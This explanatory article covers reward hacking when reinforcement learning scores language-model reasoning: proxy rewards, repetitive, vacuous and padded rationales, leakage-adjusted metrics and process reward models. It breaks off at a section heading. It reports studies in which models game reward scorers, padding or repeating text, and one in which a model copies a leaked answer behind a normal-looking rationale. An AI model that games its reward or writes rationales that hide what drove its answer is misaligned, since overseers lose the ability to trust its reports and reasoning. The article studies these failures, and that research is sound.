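# Reward hacking and degenerate rationales in reinforcement learning: how rewarding reasoning text can make it repetitive or empty

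## How reinforcement learning shapes reasoning text, and what counts as degenerate

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a rationale, and it can be anything from a two-line explanation to a chain of thought many pages long. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, a scoring rule gives the text a number, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Many training schemes score only the final answer. Some also score the rationale, based on how plausible it sounds, how many of its steps are correct, its length, or a grade from another model.

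All of these scores can rise while the reasoning gets worse. A model can repeat one sound sentence forty times, or surround a single useful step with irrelevant remarks, and score higher than it did for actual reasoning. Such a rationale is degenerate because it no longer functions as reasoning. This is a form of reward hacking, in which training raises a measured score in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the goal behind it.

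### One training step

Suppose a model is being trained on this problem: "Twelve pens cost 3 dollars each, and the shop takes 4 dollars off the total. What is the bill?" The model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The trainer samples four responses from it, each with a rationale and an answer. A checker gives 1 for the answer 32 and 0 for anything else. In this example, only one of the four responses answers 32.

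The raw rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0. What drives the update is the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe as widely used for mathematical reasoning, the baseline is the group's own average:

advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

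Here Rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct response and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. The trainer then draws new questions and repeats the process. Other algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline; Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for example, trains a second network to estimate it.

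Every token in a response shares the same advantage. If the high-scoring response includes a sentence about the history of pens, training reinforces that sentence as strongly as the multiplication. Over thousands of samples this effect mostly cancels out, because irrelevant sentences also appear in low-scoring responses, but it no longer does once any part of the reward depends on those sentences.

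Dividing by σ magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose all four responses are correct, and a small bonus for the rationale brings their rewards to 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The bonus is at most 3% of the answer reward, but it determines the entire update, almost as strongly as correctness did before. Groups like this become more common as the policy answers more of its training questions correctly.

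Trainers often subtract a cost for drift as well. What they maximise is

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The constant β sets the price of moving. Some recipes leave the penalty out: the objective that Liu and colleagues list for DAPO, a successor to GRPO, has no such term.

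### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and it is verifiable when a rule or a test checks that answer. Training assigns the whole reward to the last token of the response and zero to every earlier token. A process reward scores the reasoning text itself, as a whole or step by step. Step scores usually come from a process reward model, a network trained to score reasoning steps.

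An outcome reward cannot distinguish a derivation from a page of filler that ends in the right number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loss of information, because a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive exactly the same score. Under such a reward, good reasoning persists only to the extent that it helps the model reach the answer. The pressure to reason well is presumably strong on hard problems, but there may be hardly any on easy ones.

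A process reward trains the reasoning text directly, but the model can then learn to write text that scores well without reasoning better. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps, or cut their reasoning to extremely few steps, without becoming more accurate.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Whatever the trainer ends up counting is a proxy reward, a stand-in for a goal that nobody can score directly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of how a proxy can mislead. Write J₁(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π collects on average, and J₂(π) for the true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

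J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Reward hacking is possible when some change of policy improves the score but damages the goal. In one example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three clean rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the conflict disappears, at least for a robot that cleans a fixed set of rooms.

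Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this definition, every pair of rewards is hackable when all stochastic policies are allowed, unless the two rank the policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, so practically every rationale score is hackable in this sense, and the label does little to help a trainer predict whether a given run will go wrong.

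Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more usable test. If a proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, it is hackable when the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this formally and describes it as less strict than the 2022 definition. For a reasoning model, the natural reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning, so the test is whether training lowered its true reward.

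A model whose rationales decay into filler while its accuracy rises has hacked its reward if people will read the rationales, learn from them or use them to check the model, but not if the only goal is correct answers. A trainer has to decide what the goal is before any measurement of hacking means much.

Over a training run, hacking usually shows up as two curves that part ways. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured them without paying for human judges. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models on the labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and tracked the score from the large "gold" model. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed,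 peaked and fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. A little calculus puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and past that point further optimisation costs quality. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, a higher proxy score would always bring a higher gold score, though the gain would be smaller than the proxy indicated. Simple noise therefore does not explain the fall in the gold score, which points to another cause, such as outputs that the proxy systematically overrates.

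These were small models by present standards, and the experiment scored whole responses to instructions, not rationales. In the later *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget, which limits how far the trainer lets the policy move. Because of the logarithm, a trainer who doubles the KL budget has to square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, to get the full benefit.

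### Four kinds of degenerate rationale

The pen problem is enough to show all four.

| Kind | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | The text keeps returning to the same statement and gets nothing new from it | "12 × 3 = 36, so the pens cost 36. 12 × 3 = 36, so the pens cost 36. 12 × 3 = 36, so" |
| Vacuous | The text adds nothing that bears on the answer beyond the question and the answer themselves | "Considering the prices and the discount with care, we find that the bill is 32." |
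| Padded | Real steps are present, among material that does no work | "Pens are useful for writing. 12 × 3 = 36. Note that 36 is even. 36 − 4 = 32." |
| Broken off | The text stops before the reasoning arrives anywhere | "12 × 3 = 36, and the discount then" |

Repetition is the easiest of these to count. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, mark a response as looping when any sequence of 30 consecutive tokens appears at least 20 times. This kind of count detects loops late. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, grouped the sentences of looping rationales by the model's internal representations of them and found that the sentences start to repeat the same meaning in different words before they repeat the wording itself.

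Reinforcement learning produced broken-off text before reasoning models existed. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a summariser with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, as the reward. The model had the highest ROUGE scores in their comparison but wrote the least readable summaries. Their most common fault was short, truncated sentences towards the end.

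### Wrong, unfaithful and usefully repetitive text

A rationale can be wrong without being degenerate. "12 × 3 = 38, and 38 − 4 = 34" contains an error, but each step is a claim that a reader can check.

Unfaithful rationales, which read as sound reasoning but did not drive the answer, are harder to classify. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) produced them deliberately by putting the correct answer into each mathematics prompt, disguised as a problem number, and training models on final answers alone. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy the number. Its rationales still looked like ordinary attempts, with self-corrections, and some contained a mistake that happened to lead to the leaked answer. When the researchers cut a rationale short and forced an early reply, the model could already give the leaked number. Rationale length did not reveal the copying,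 because it changed in much the same way in a model trained without the leak. A reader can usually recognise a degenerate rationale from the text, but detecting an unfaithful one requires an experiment on the model. The two can also share a cause. In the study's coding experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a loophole in its reward stopped writing any reasoning, the extreme case of an empty rationale.

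Some repetition is useful. "Check: 32 + 4 = 36, and 36 ÷ 12 = 3" repeats numbers already in the text, but it could have exposed an error. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning to Break the Loop* against penalizing all repetition, because names and set phrases have to recur in any long text. A reasonable test is whether the repeated step could have come out differently and changed what followed.

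Some cases are hard to classify with this test. Pipis and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on a contest problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. When a mistake leads to a contradiction, the model restarts its analysis, as a careful solver would. It then makes the same mistake and reaches the same contradiction several more times. Each restart looks diligent on its own, so the loop is visible only in the whole trace.

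### Why repetition is the easiest exploit to find

A scorer that rates each reasoning step separately will tend to give a second "12 × 3 = 36" about the same score as the first, because it is just as true. If the trainer adds up the scores, ten copies of a step scoring 0.9 total 9. Averaging the scores reduces the gain from repetition but does not remove it. A rationale with one step scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.5 averages 0.70, and adding three more copies of the higher-scoring step raises the average to 0.82.

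Training can reinforce only text that the policy has already sampled, so a model can't learn a high-reward exploit that it never samples. Language models produce repetitive text very often. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) fed repeated phrases to a language model and found that each copy made the phrase more probable, creating a positive feedback loop. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including randomly sampled ones.

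Xu and colleagues measured this effect in a model with 750 million parameters. When a sentence had appeared once before, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off near a ceiling. Sentences that were more probable at the start rose faster and reached higher probabilities. This is a problem for rewarding plausible reasoning, because such a reward favours fluent, unsurprising sentences, which are the most prone to repeat. If the reward is predictability itself, the tenth copy will tend to score better than the first. The KL penalty gives limited protection because the reference model also tends to repeat sentences, so continuing a loop adds little to the penalty.

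Looping became less common after GPT-2, the model used in the 2019 experiments, as instruction-tuned models improved, but it returned with reasoning models. Every open reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested on contest mathematics looped at low temperature, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next token. At the lowest temperatures, the looping rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Duan and colleagues built 700 problems to provoke loops and found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model repeated whole sentences in 45% of its responses, compared with under 1% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. Claude Opus 4.1, a commercial model from 2025, did so in 0.3% of responses with its reasoning mode on. Reasoning models therefore vary widely in how often they loop.

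Pipis and colleagues propose that models repeat themselves because restating a known fact is easy to learn and making progress is hard. Suppose the training text restates 30% of the time and advances 70% of the time, but the model cannot tell which of five possible advances is right. It spreads the 70% over all five, at 14% each, so restating becomes the most likely single move. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) instead attribute repetition to the training data, because they found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and repetition in output. The two accounts are compatible. In a synthetic path-finding task, Pipis and colleagues made just 0.1% of the training examples loop, and the model's probability of repeating a loop again then rose towards 1 as the loop went on.

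Looping largely disappears at higher temperatures, so a trainer who samples that way will see fewer loops. But rarity gives little protection, because reinforcement learning makes a rare response more common if it has a large advantage. The policy also trains on its own output, so a handful of well-rewarded repetitive rationales might have the same effect as the handful of looping examples in the path-finding task. This last point is an inference, because these experiments studied repetition in existing models or in small models trained on synthetic text, and none of them rewarded a rationale.

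## Measuring the quality of a whole rationale

In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to explain its answers, using rewards that scored each explanation as a whole. One of these rewards, a score for factual accuracy, produced text that was accurate but repetitive. For the question "Can a snow leopard swim?", a version of the model trained with that reward wrote "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat."

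Researchers have proposed several other measures of rationale quality. How well empty text scores on each depends largely on whether the formula includes the question, the answer, both or neither.

### Scores that leave out the question

Ramnath and colleagues call a rationale plausible if it makes sense on its own. They measure this with VERA, a network of 11 billion parameters trained to judge commonsense statements:

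plausibility(R) = VERA(R)

Here R is the rationale, and the score ranges from 0 to 1. "Cows can fly" should score low and "The snow leopard is a cat" should score high. The question is not an input, so the second sentence would get the same score for any question in the dataset. A policy could in principle score well by giving the same truism as its rationale for every question.

Factuality is a similar score for facts about history and the world. Ramnath and colleagues first tried a dedicated fact checker called LOREN, but each score required a call to a web service, which was too inefficient for a method that repeatedly scores new text. They instead asked a general language model, Flan-T5-XXL, whether the rationale was factually correct and used the probability of "yes" as the reward, which they describe as a weaker metric. Like plausibility, it gives a true statement full credit whether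 or not the statement helps with the question.

Diversity measures repetition by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

diversity(R) = (U₂ / T₂) × (U₃ / T₃) × (U₄ / T₄)

Tₙ is the total number of n-grams in the rationale, and Uₙ is the number of different ones. For example, "the snow leopard is a cat" written twice without punctuation has 12 words, which form 11 pairs, 10 triples and 9 runs of four. Only 6 of each are different, so the score is 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22. A third copy lowers it to about 0.05, so the measure heavily penalizes verbatim repetition.

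The same sentence written once scores 1.0, though it is just as useless for deciding whether a snow leopard can swim. An actual argument scores lower, because a deduction has to mention its terms more than once. For example, "Snow leopards are big cats. Big cats can swim. So snow leopards can swim." has 13 word pairs, of which 10 are different. Its three-word and four-word sequences are all different, so it scores 10/13, or about 0.77.

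The measure also misses loops that change their wording, and according to Duan and colleagues, looping rationales tend to begin this way. Trainers still use versions of the measure. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, reports penalising repeated three-word runs because the models had started to repeat phrases to collect a reward for length.

### Scores for helping to predict the answer

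Consistency brings in both the question and the answer:

consistency(R) = P(answer | question, R) − P(answer | question)

The probabilities come from two separate models, one trained to answer questions with a rationale in its input and the other to answer them without one. The formula uses the dataset's correct answer, and the score ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the model without a rationale gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 for the snow leopard question. Adding "The snow leopard is a cat" might raise this to 0.62, for a score of 0.02. So consistency detects irrelevance, which plausibility and diversity do not. The argument about big cats might raise the probability to 0.90, for a score of 0.30. But "The answer is yes" would raise it to about 0.99, for a score of 0.39. These probabilities are illustrative, but one should expect this order, because the measure rewards making the answer easy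 to predict, and stating the answer makes it easiest to predict.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored rationales for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts to answer. They used RQ, an accuracy-based version of consistency that subtracts the share of questions a model gets right without the rationale from the share it gets right with it. Human-written rationales scored 0.138. A sentence that only turned the question and its answer into a statement scored 0.376, and a bare statement of the answer scored 0.406.

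The researchers wrote the texts behind these figures knowing the correct answer, whereas a policy in training has to guess it. If the policy writes "The answer is no" about the snow leopard, the probability of "yes" drops to about 0.01 and the score is −0.59. A policy that only states answers therefore gets roughly the same reward for consistency as an outcome reward would already have given it. The consistency reward then acts as a second outcome reward instead of rewarding reasoning, although the exploit doesn't break the training run.

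Subtracting P(answer | question) has no effect in GRPO, because the term is the same for every response to a given question and cancels when the trainer subtracts the group's average. It matters only in methods that compare scores across questions.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to control for rationales that give the answer away. Their measure, LAS, starts from simulatability, meaning how well an observer can predict what a model will output. A second language model, T5-Base, plays the observer. For each example, the gain is

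gain = [observer right with question and rationale] − [observer right with question alone]

where each bracket is 1 if the observer predicts the model's output and 0 if it does not. A rationale counts as leaking if the observer can predict the output from the rationale without the question. LAS is then the plain average of two group means:

LAS = ½ × (mean gain of non-leaking rationales + mean gain of leaking rationales)

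Hase and colleagues did not simply discard leaking rationales, because good explanations usually leak. They estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset leaked, and about 97% in another.

The adjustment weakens the reward for leaking but does not remove it. Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak, and the observer gets 60% right from the question alone in both groups. With the rationales, it gets all 90 leaking cases right, a gain of 0.40. It gets 7 of the other 10 right, a gain of 0.10. LAS is the average of the two gains, 0.25. If the policy makes the last ten rationales leak too, the non-leaking group is empty and the formula divides by zero. If a trainer patched this by dropping the empty group, the score would rise to 0.40.

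LAS did not correlate well with people's ratings of the explanations. The best predictor of those ratings was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so human raters are not an obvious remedy.

Hase and colleagues also trained models on a version of the measure, using the reward α · P(output | question, rationale) − (1 − α) · P(output | rationale). At α = ½, this gives no reward for a rationale that only states the answer. Reinforcement learning with this reward was unstable. A gradient-based alternative cut leakage from about 86% to 75% for one model on commonsense questions, but only one of its four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

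### Discounting what the question and answer already say

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, went after vacuous rationales directly. They write one on purpose and measure how much better the real rationale is. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the deliberately vacuous rationale b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

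REV(R) = log g(answer | R, b) − log g′(answer | b)

where g and g′ are two evaluation models, one fine-tuned to predict the answer from the rationale together with b and the other from b alone. If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 and a remark about cold slowing mould raises this to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.5), about 0.59. A rationale that only repeats b should score about zero, and one that points to a different answer should score below zero.

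On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, vacuous rationales scored low on REV and high on LAS and RQ. Chen and colleagues had crowdworkers judge rationales from four sources on 230 questions, and REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did.

REV doesn't measure whether a rationale is true, so a confident, detailed argument for a wrong answer scores well. When Chen and colleagues tested two large models, GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and its rationales had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59% correctly and averaged 0.99. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

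A more awkward problem is that REV can detect new information only if the baseline b leaves some doubt about the answer. For a yes/no question, a baseline such as "A snow leopard can swim" leaves none. Jiang and colleagues found that the ranking then reverses, with human-written rationales at the bottom.

The RORA paper proposes a measure of the same name that tries to make the evaluator ignore words that give away the answer. A small model first learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and the words it relies on most count as leaks. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. The evaluator then trains on the original and rewritten versions, with a penalty that pushes it to use only information that predicts the answer equally well in all of them. The score is the gain in the answer's log-probability over a model that has only the question.

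The table shows results from Jiang and colleagues for text of known quality. The measures use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Measure | Question set | Human-written rationale | Question and answer restated | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | StrategyQA | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | StrategyQA | 0.024 | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | StrategyQA | −0.038 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
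| RORA | StrategyQA | 0.115 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RQ | ECQA | 0.425 | 0.402 | 0.432 |
| LAS | ECQA | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| REV | ECQA | 0.284 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| RORA | ECQA | 1.30 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

Only RORA ranks the human-written rationales first on both sets. On individual examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments, compared with 0.05 for REV. That is better but still modest, and RORA does not check facts either.

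RORA also measures a fixed collection of rationales. A policy's wording changes as training proceeds, so using RORA as a reward would presumably require retraining the leak detector and the evaluator along the way. Otherwise the policy might learn to leak the answer in a way that was absent from the detector's training data.

### Training on several scores at once

Ramnath and colleagues' method, MaRio, trains T5-Large, a model with 0.7 billion parameters, roughly 200 times smaller than GPT-3. GPT-3 first wrote five rationales for each training question, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct answer. They trained T5-Large to imitate these rationales, then trained it further with four rewards: plausibility, consistency, diversity and whether its own answer was correct.

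The second stage used Quark, an algorithm that works with labels instead of advantages. Quark scores the model's rationales, sorts them into bins by score and gives each bin a control token, a special marker in the text. The model learns to associate each token with rationales of that quality. To get the best rationales later, the user supplies the top bin's token. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version, and GPT-3's rationales stay in the training pool.

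MaRio gives each reward its own set of markers. The Classic version trains the model with all the sets from the start, while the Additive version adds them one at a time.

Ramnath and colleagues compared MaRio with the imitation-trained model and with three simpler ways of using the same signals. The product baseline multiplied the rewards into a single number and used Quark to optimize it. Accuracy filtering repeatedly sampled new rationales, discarded those with wrong answers and trained on the rest. Full filtering also discarded rationales that scored below a threshold for plausibility, diversity or consistency.

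The table shows accuracy in percent, and each row uses the better version of MaRio. The last column gives the share of questions on which at least two of three annotators preferred only MaRio's rationale when comparing it with the imitation-trained model's.

| Question set | Imitation | Product | Accuracy filter | Full filter | MaRio | Annotators prefer MaRio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.64 | 62.01 | 61.57 | 61.35 | 65.07 | 83.15 |
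| QuaRel | 76.99 | 79.53 | 79.53 | 76.45 | 79.89 | 75.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.65 | 61.65 | 65.86 | 56.63 | 66.06 | 71.49 |
| NumerSense | 46.23 | 50.75 | 51.76 | 46.73 | 55.28 | 67.44 |
| QASC | 58.64 | 57.88 | 57.78 | 57.02 | 60.15 | 66.6 |

MaRio has the best accuracy in every row, though sometimes by a fraction of a point, and picking the better of its versions makes its results look slightly stronger. On StrategyQA, for example, the Classic version reached only 60.26%, below all three simpler methods. The preference results are much more convincing than the accuracy results.

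The automatic scores changed far less than the annotators' preferences. On StrategyQA, plausibility rose from 0.33 to 0.39, consistency from −0.02 to 0.04 and diversity from 0.95 to 0.97. The imitation-trained model already scored at least 0.95 for diversity on all five sets, so this score had almost no room to rise, and rewarding it mainly guarded against new repetition.

The accuracy filter baseline helps show whether correct answers come with good rationales. It was more accurate than imitation on four of the five datasets, but plausibility rose by at most 0.02, and on QASC it fell from 0.44 to 0.39. On OpenBookQA, the accuracy filter and MaRio scored nearly the same on all the automatic measures, so Ramnath and colleagues ran a separate human comparison. Annotators preferred MaRio's rationale on about 70% of the questions and the filtered model's on about 23%.

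Ramnath and colleagues conclude that optimising for accuracy does not naturally improve rationales, and their results support this for a model of this size. The OpenBookQA comparison is also evidence against the measures, because the scores barely reflected a difference that was plain to the annotators.

### How the factuality reward failed

StrategyQA depends on historical and general facts, so Ramnath and colleagues ran extra experiments there with factuality as the reward, measured by the Flan-T5-XXL yes/no score. Training on this score alone led the model to repeat itself, as in the snow leopard rationale. They then trained on factuality and diversity together, and the model began to write incomplete rationales. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it wrote only "Hypothermia is a condition in which the body is unable to produce enough heat."

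That sentence comes close to maximizing the trainer's reward. It is at least roughly true, and it repeats no word pair, so its diversity is 1.0. A second sentence about the heat on Venus would have made it an explanation, but it would also have risked a factual error and repeated wording, with no reward for relevance to offset those risks. Ramnath and colleagues do not describe this mechanism, but it follows from the two formulas.

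Ramnath and colleagues found the same repetition in Flan-T5-XL, a larger model that they had only prompted, so the policy didn't have to learn it through reinforcement learning. For one question, Flan-T5-XL wrote that Fiat Chrysler is a brand of automobiles and then that it is a brand of cars. The diversity score would fall because only the last word differs, but a looser paraphrase would go undetected.

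MaRio's main runs did not fail in this way, probably in large part because they included consistency and correctness, which depend on the question, unlike factuality and diversity. But the runs differed in other respects too, and Ramnath and colleagues did not test adding consistency to the failed combination of factuality and diversity. They give one example of each failure, so the experiment shows that these exploits can happen but not how often.

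### Newer models and training methods

A model of 0.7 billion parameters is very small by present standards, and Quark differs from the methods most used now. Later studies have used larger models and mostly advantage-based reinforcement learning. At least two of them also found repetition, in both cases when the model was rewarded for matching a good piece of reasoning.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that judges answers and writes critiques to support its verdicts. Part of the model's reward depended on how similar its critiques were to human ones. The researchers first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. This led the model to write too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results. They then tried an F1 score, which also depends on the share of the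 model's points that match the human's. Late in long training runs, the model repeated identical critiques, making its responses very long. As it did so, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

Repeating a matching point can raise F1, even though F1 should have discouraged padding. If two of a model's four points match, its precision is 50%. Adding four copies of the matching points raises precision to six out of eight, or 75%, unless the comparison removes duplicates. This explanation for the padding is an inference, but it fits the remedy, which was to instruct the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first.

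*VAGEN* (2025) trained agents that act over many turns on the basis of images, and part of their reward depended on the quality of their reasoning about the current state. The agents learned sentences that had earned high rewards and reused them in states where they did not apply. The entropy of their output, a measure of its variety, fell noticeably. MaRio's diversity score would miss this repetition across states because it checks only for repetition within a single rationale. *VAGEN* compared the reasoning with a correct description of the state and subtracted 0.1 when a response was both repetitive and wrong.

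MaRio's finding about accuracy has held up in larger models, with an important exception. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), rewarding only the correct label shortened the model's reasoning from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving very brief or empty text followed by "True" or "False".

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied the question more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for the answer alone. Then they applied two new measures. Causal importance is high if the model's probability for its answer changes a lot when the researchers cut the rationale short:

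CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the rationale's length in tokens, and pₖ is the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. Sufficiency uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier. The researchers delete the answer from the rationale and ask the verifier for the answer twice, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 otherwise.

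Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On the others, training with reasoning did about 18 points better. So outcome rewards improve reasoning when the task requires it, which is the exception to MaRio's finding.

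A related split appears when the reward is a form of information gain. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded each rationale by the log-probability that the policy gave to the reference answer after producing the rationale. This is the first half of the consistency formula in logarithmic form, with the policy as its own evaluator. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with short answers, and on proofs and general instructions with long answers.

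The reward worked on the mathematics problems. It raised Llama 3.2's success rate on the MATH benchmark from 17% to 43%, about the same as an ordinary outcome reward did. The reasoning became shorter at first, then recovered to about 300 tokens. Fine-tuning without any reasoning reached only 14%.

On the proofs, the same model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which 5 were probably formatting, since a model trained without reasoning also produced 5. The two models predicted the reference proofs equally well. The reward had not failed in the usual sense, because the lost text was not improving the predictions. But a trainer who wanted readable reasoning about proofs would have ended up with none.

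Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer rationales went with lower probabilities for the reference answer even before training, which likely triggered the collapse by favouring shorter rationales from the start. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the rationales from shrinking but hurt performance. First training the model to write long answers after a rationale also stabilised rationale length, but performance only matched plain fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues (2025) used a related reward and eventually outperformed fine-tuning, after training for about ten times as long. The collapse may therefore depend partly on the amount of training.

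In the most encouraging result, Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Both measures improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. Each measure has an obvious weakness, though. A rationale can pass the sufficiency test by copying the question, since the verifier then has the same information both times. A model could score well on causal importance by writing filler and revealing its answer only in the last few tokens.

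Yu and colleagues anticipated the copying and rescored the rationales with a stricter version of sufficiency that first removes any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained. They did not test the filler exploit separately, but training on causal importance generally raised sufficiency too. Filler that ends in a bare answer would fail the sufficiency test once the answer was removed, so that exploit probably explains little of the gain.

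On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on a few worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, before training on outcomes alone. With 64 explanations, sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them, and final accuracy was also higher. The added rewards did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks that the model could hardly do at the start, because they carry no information about how to solve those tasks.

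## Scoring each reasoning step

Process reward models (PRMs) score every step of a rationale. This is supposed to show the policy which part of its reasoning went wrong, which a single score for the whole rationale cannot do. PRMs work well for choosing among finished solutions, but less reliably as a training reward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek counted PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts when it built the R1 reasoning model.

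PRMs make mistakes, but much of the problem comes from how the trainer combines step scores into a reward. Each method rewards a different kind of degenerate rationale.

### Training and using a PRM

A PRM is usually a language model whose last layer the trainer has swapped for one that outputs a number. Given the question q and the first k steps of a solution, written pₖ, it outputs a score r(q, pₖ) for the latest step. Training minimises

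Loss(yₖ, r(q, pₖ))

where yₖ is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. The loss is usually binary cross-entropy, which pushes the score towards the probability that such a step has the label 1.

The labels are expensive. PRM800K, the most widely used set, took 800,000 human judgments to cover only 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues point out in *ScalePRM* (2025). A cheaper method uses a language model to test each step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. (This is a different group from the Gao, Schulman and Hilton who measured overoptimization in 2022.)

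Labeling a step by whether the solution can still reach the correct answer doesn't measure whether the step helped. A step such as "Understand the pattern" does no harm, so it will tend to count as correct.

PRMs first proved useful for selecting among answers. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to pick one of 1,024 answers that another model had written for each problem. They ranked the answers by roughly the score of their worst step, a common choice for this task. On the MATH benchmark, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common of the 1,024 answers and 62.6% for the answer with the best PRM score.

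The same PRM got an F1 score of only 57.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. Selection can still work despite the PRM's mistakes because the candidate answers come from a model that was never trained against it. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to these mistakes because it trains the model to produce whatever the PRM overrates.

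### Turning step scores into a reward

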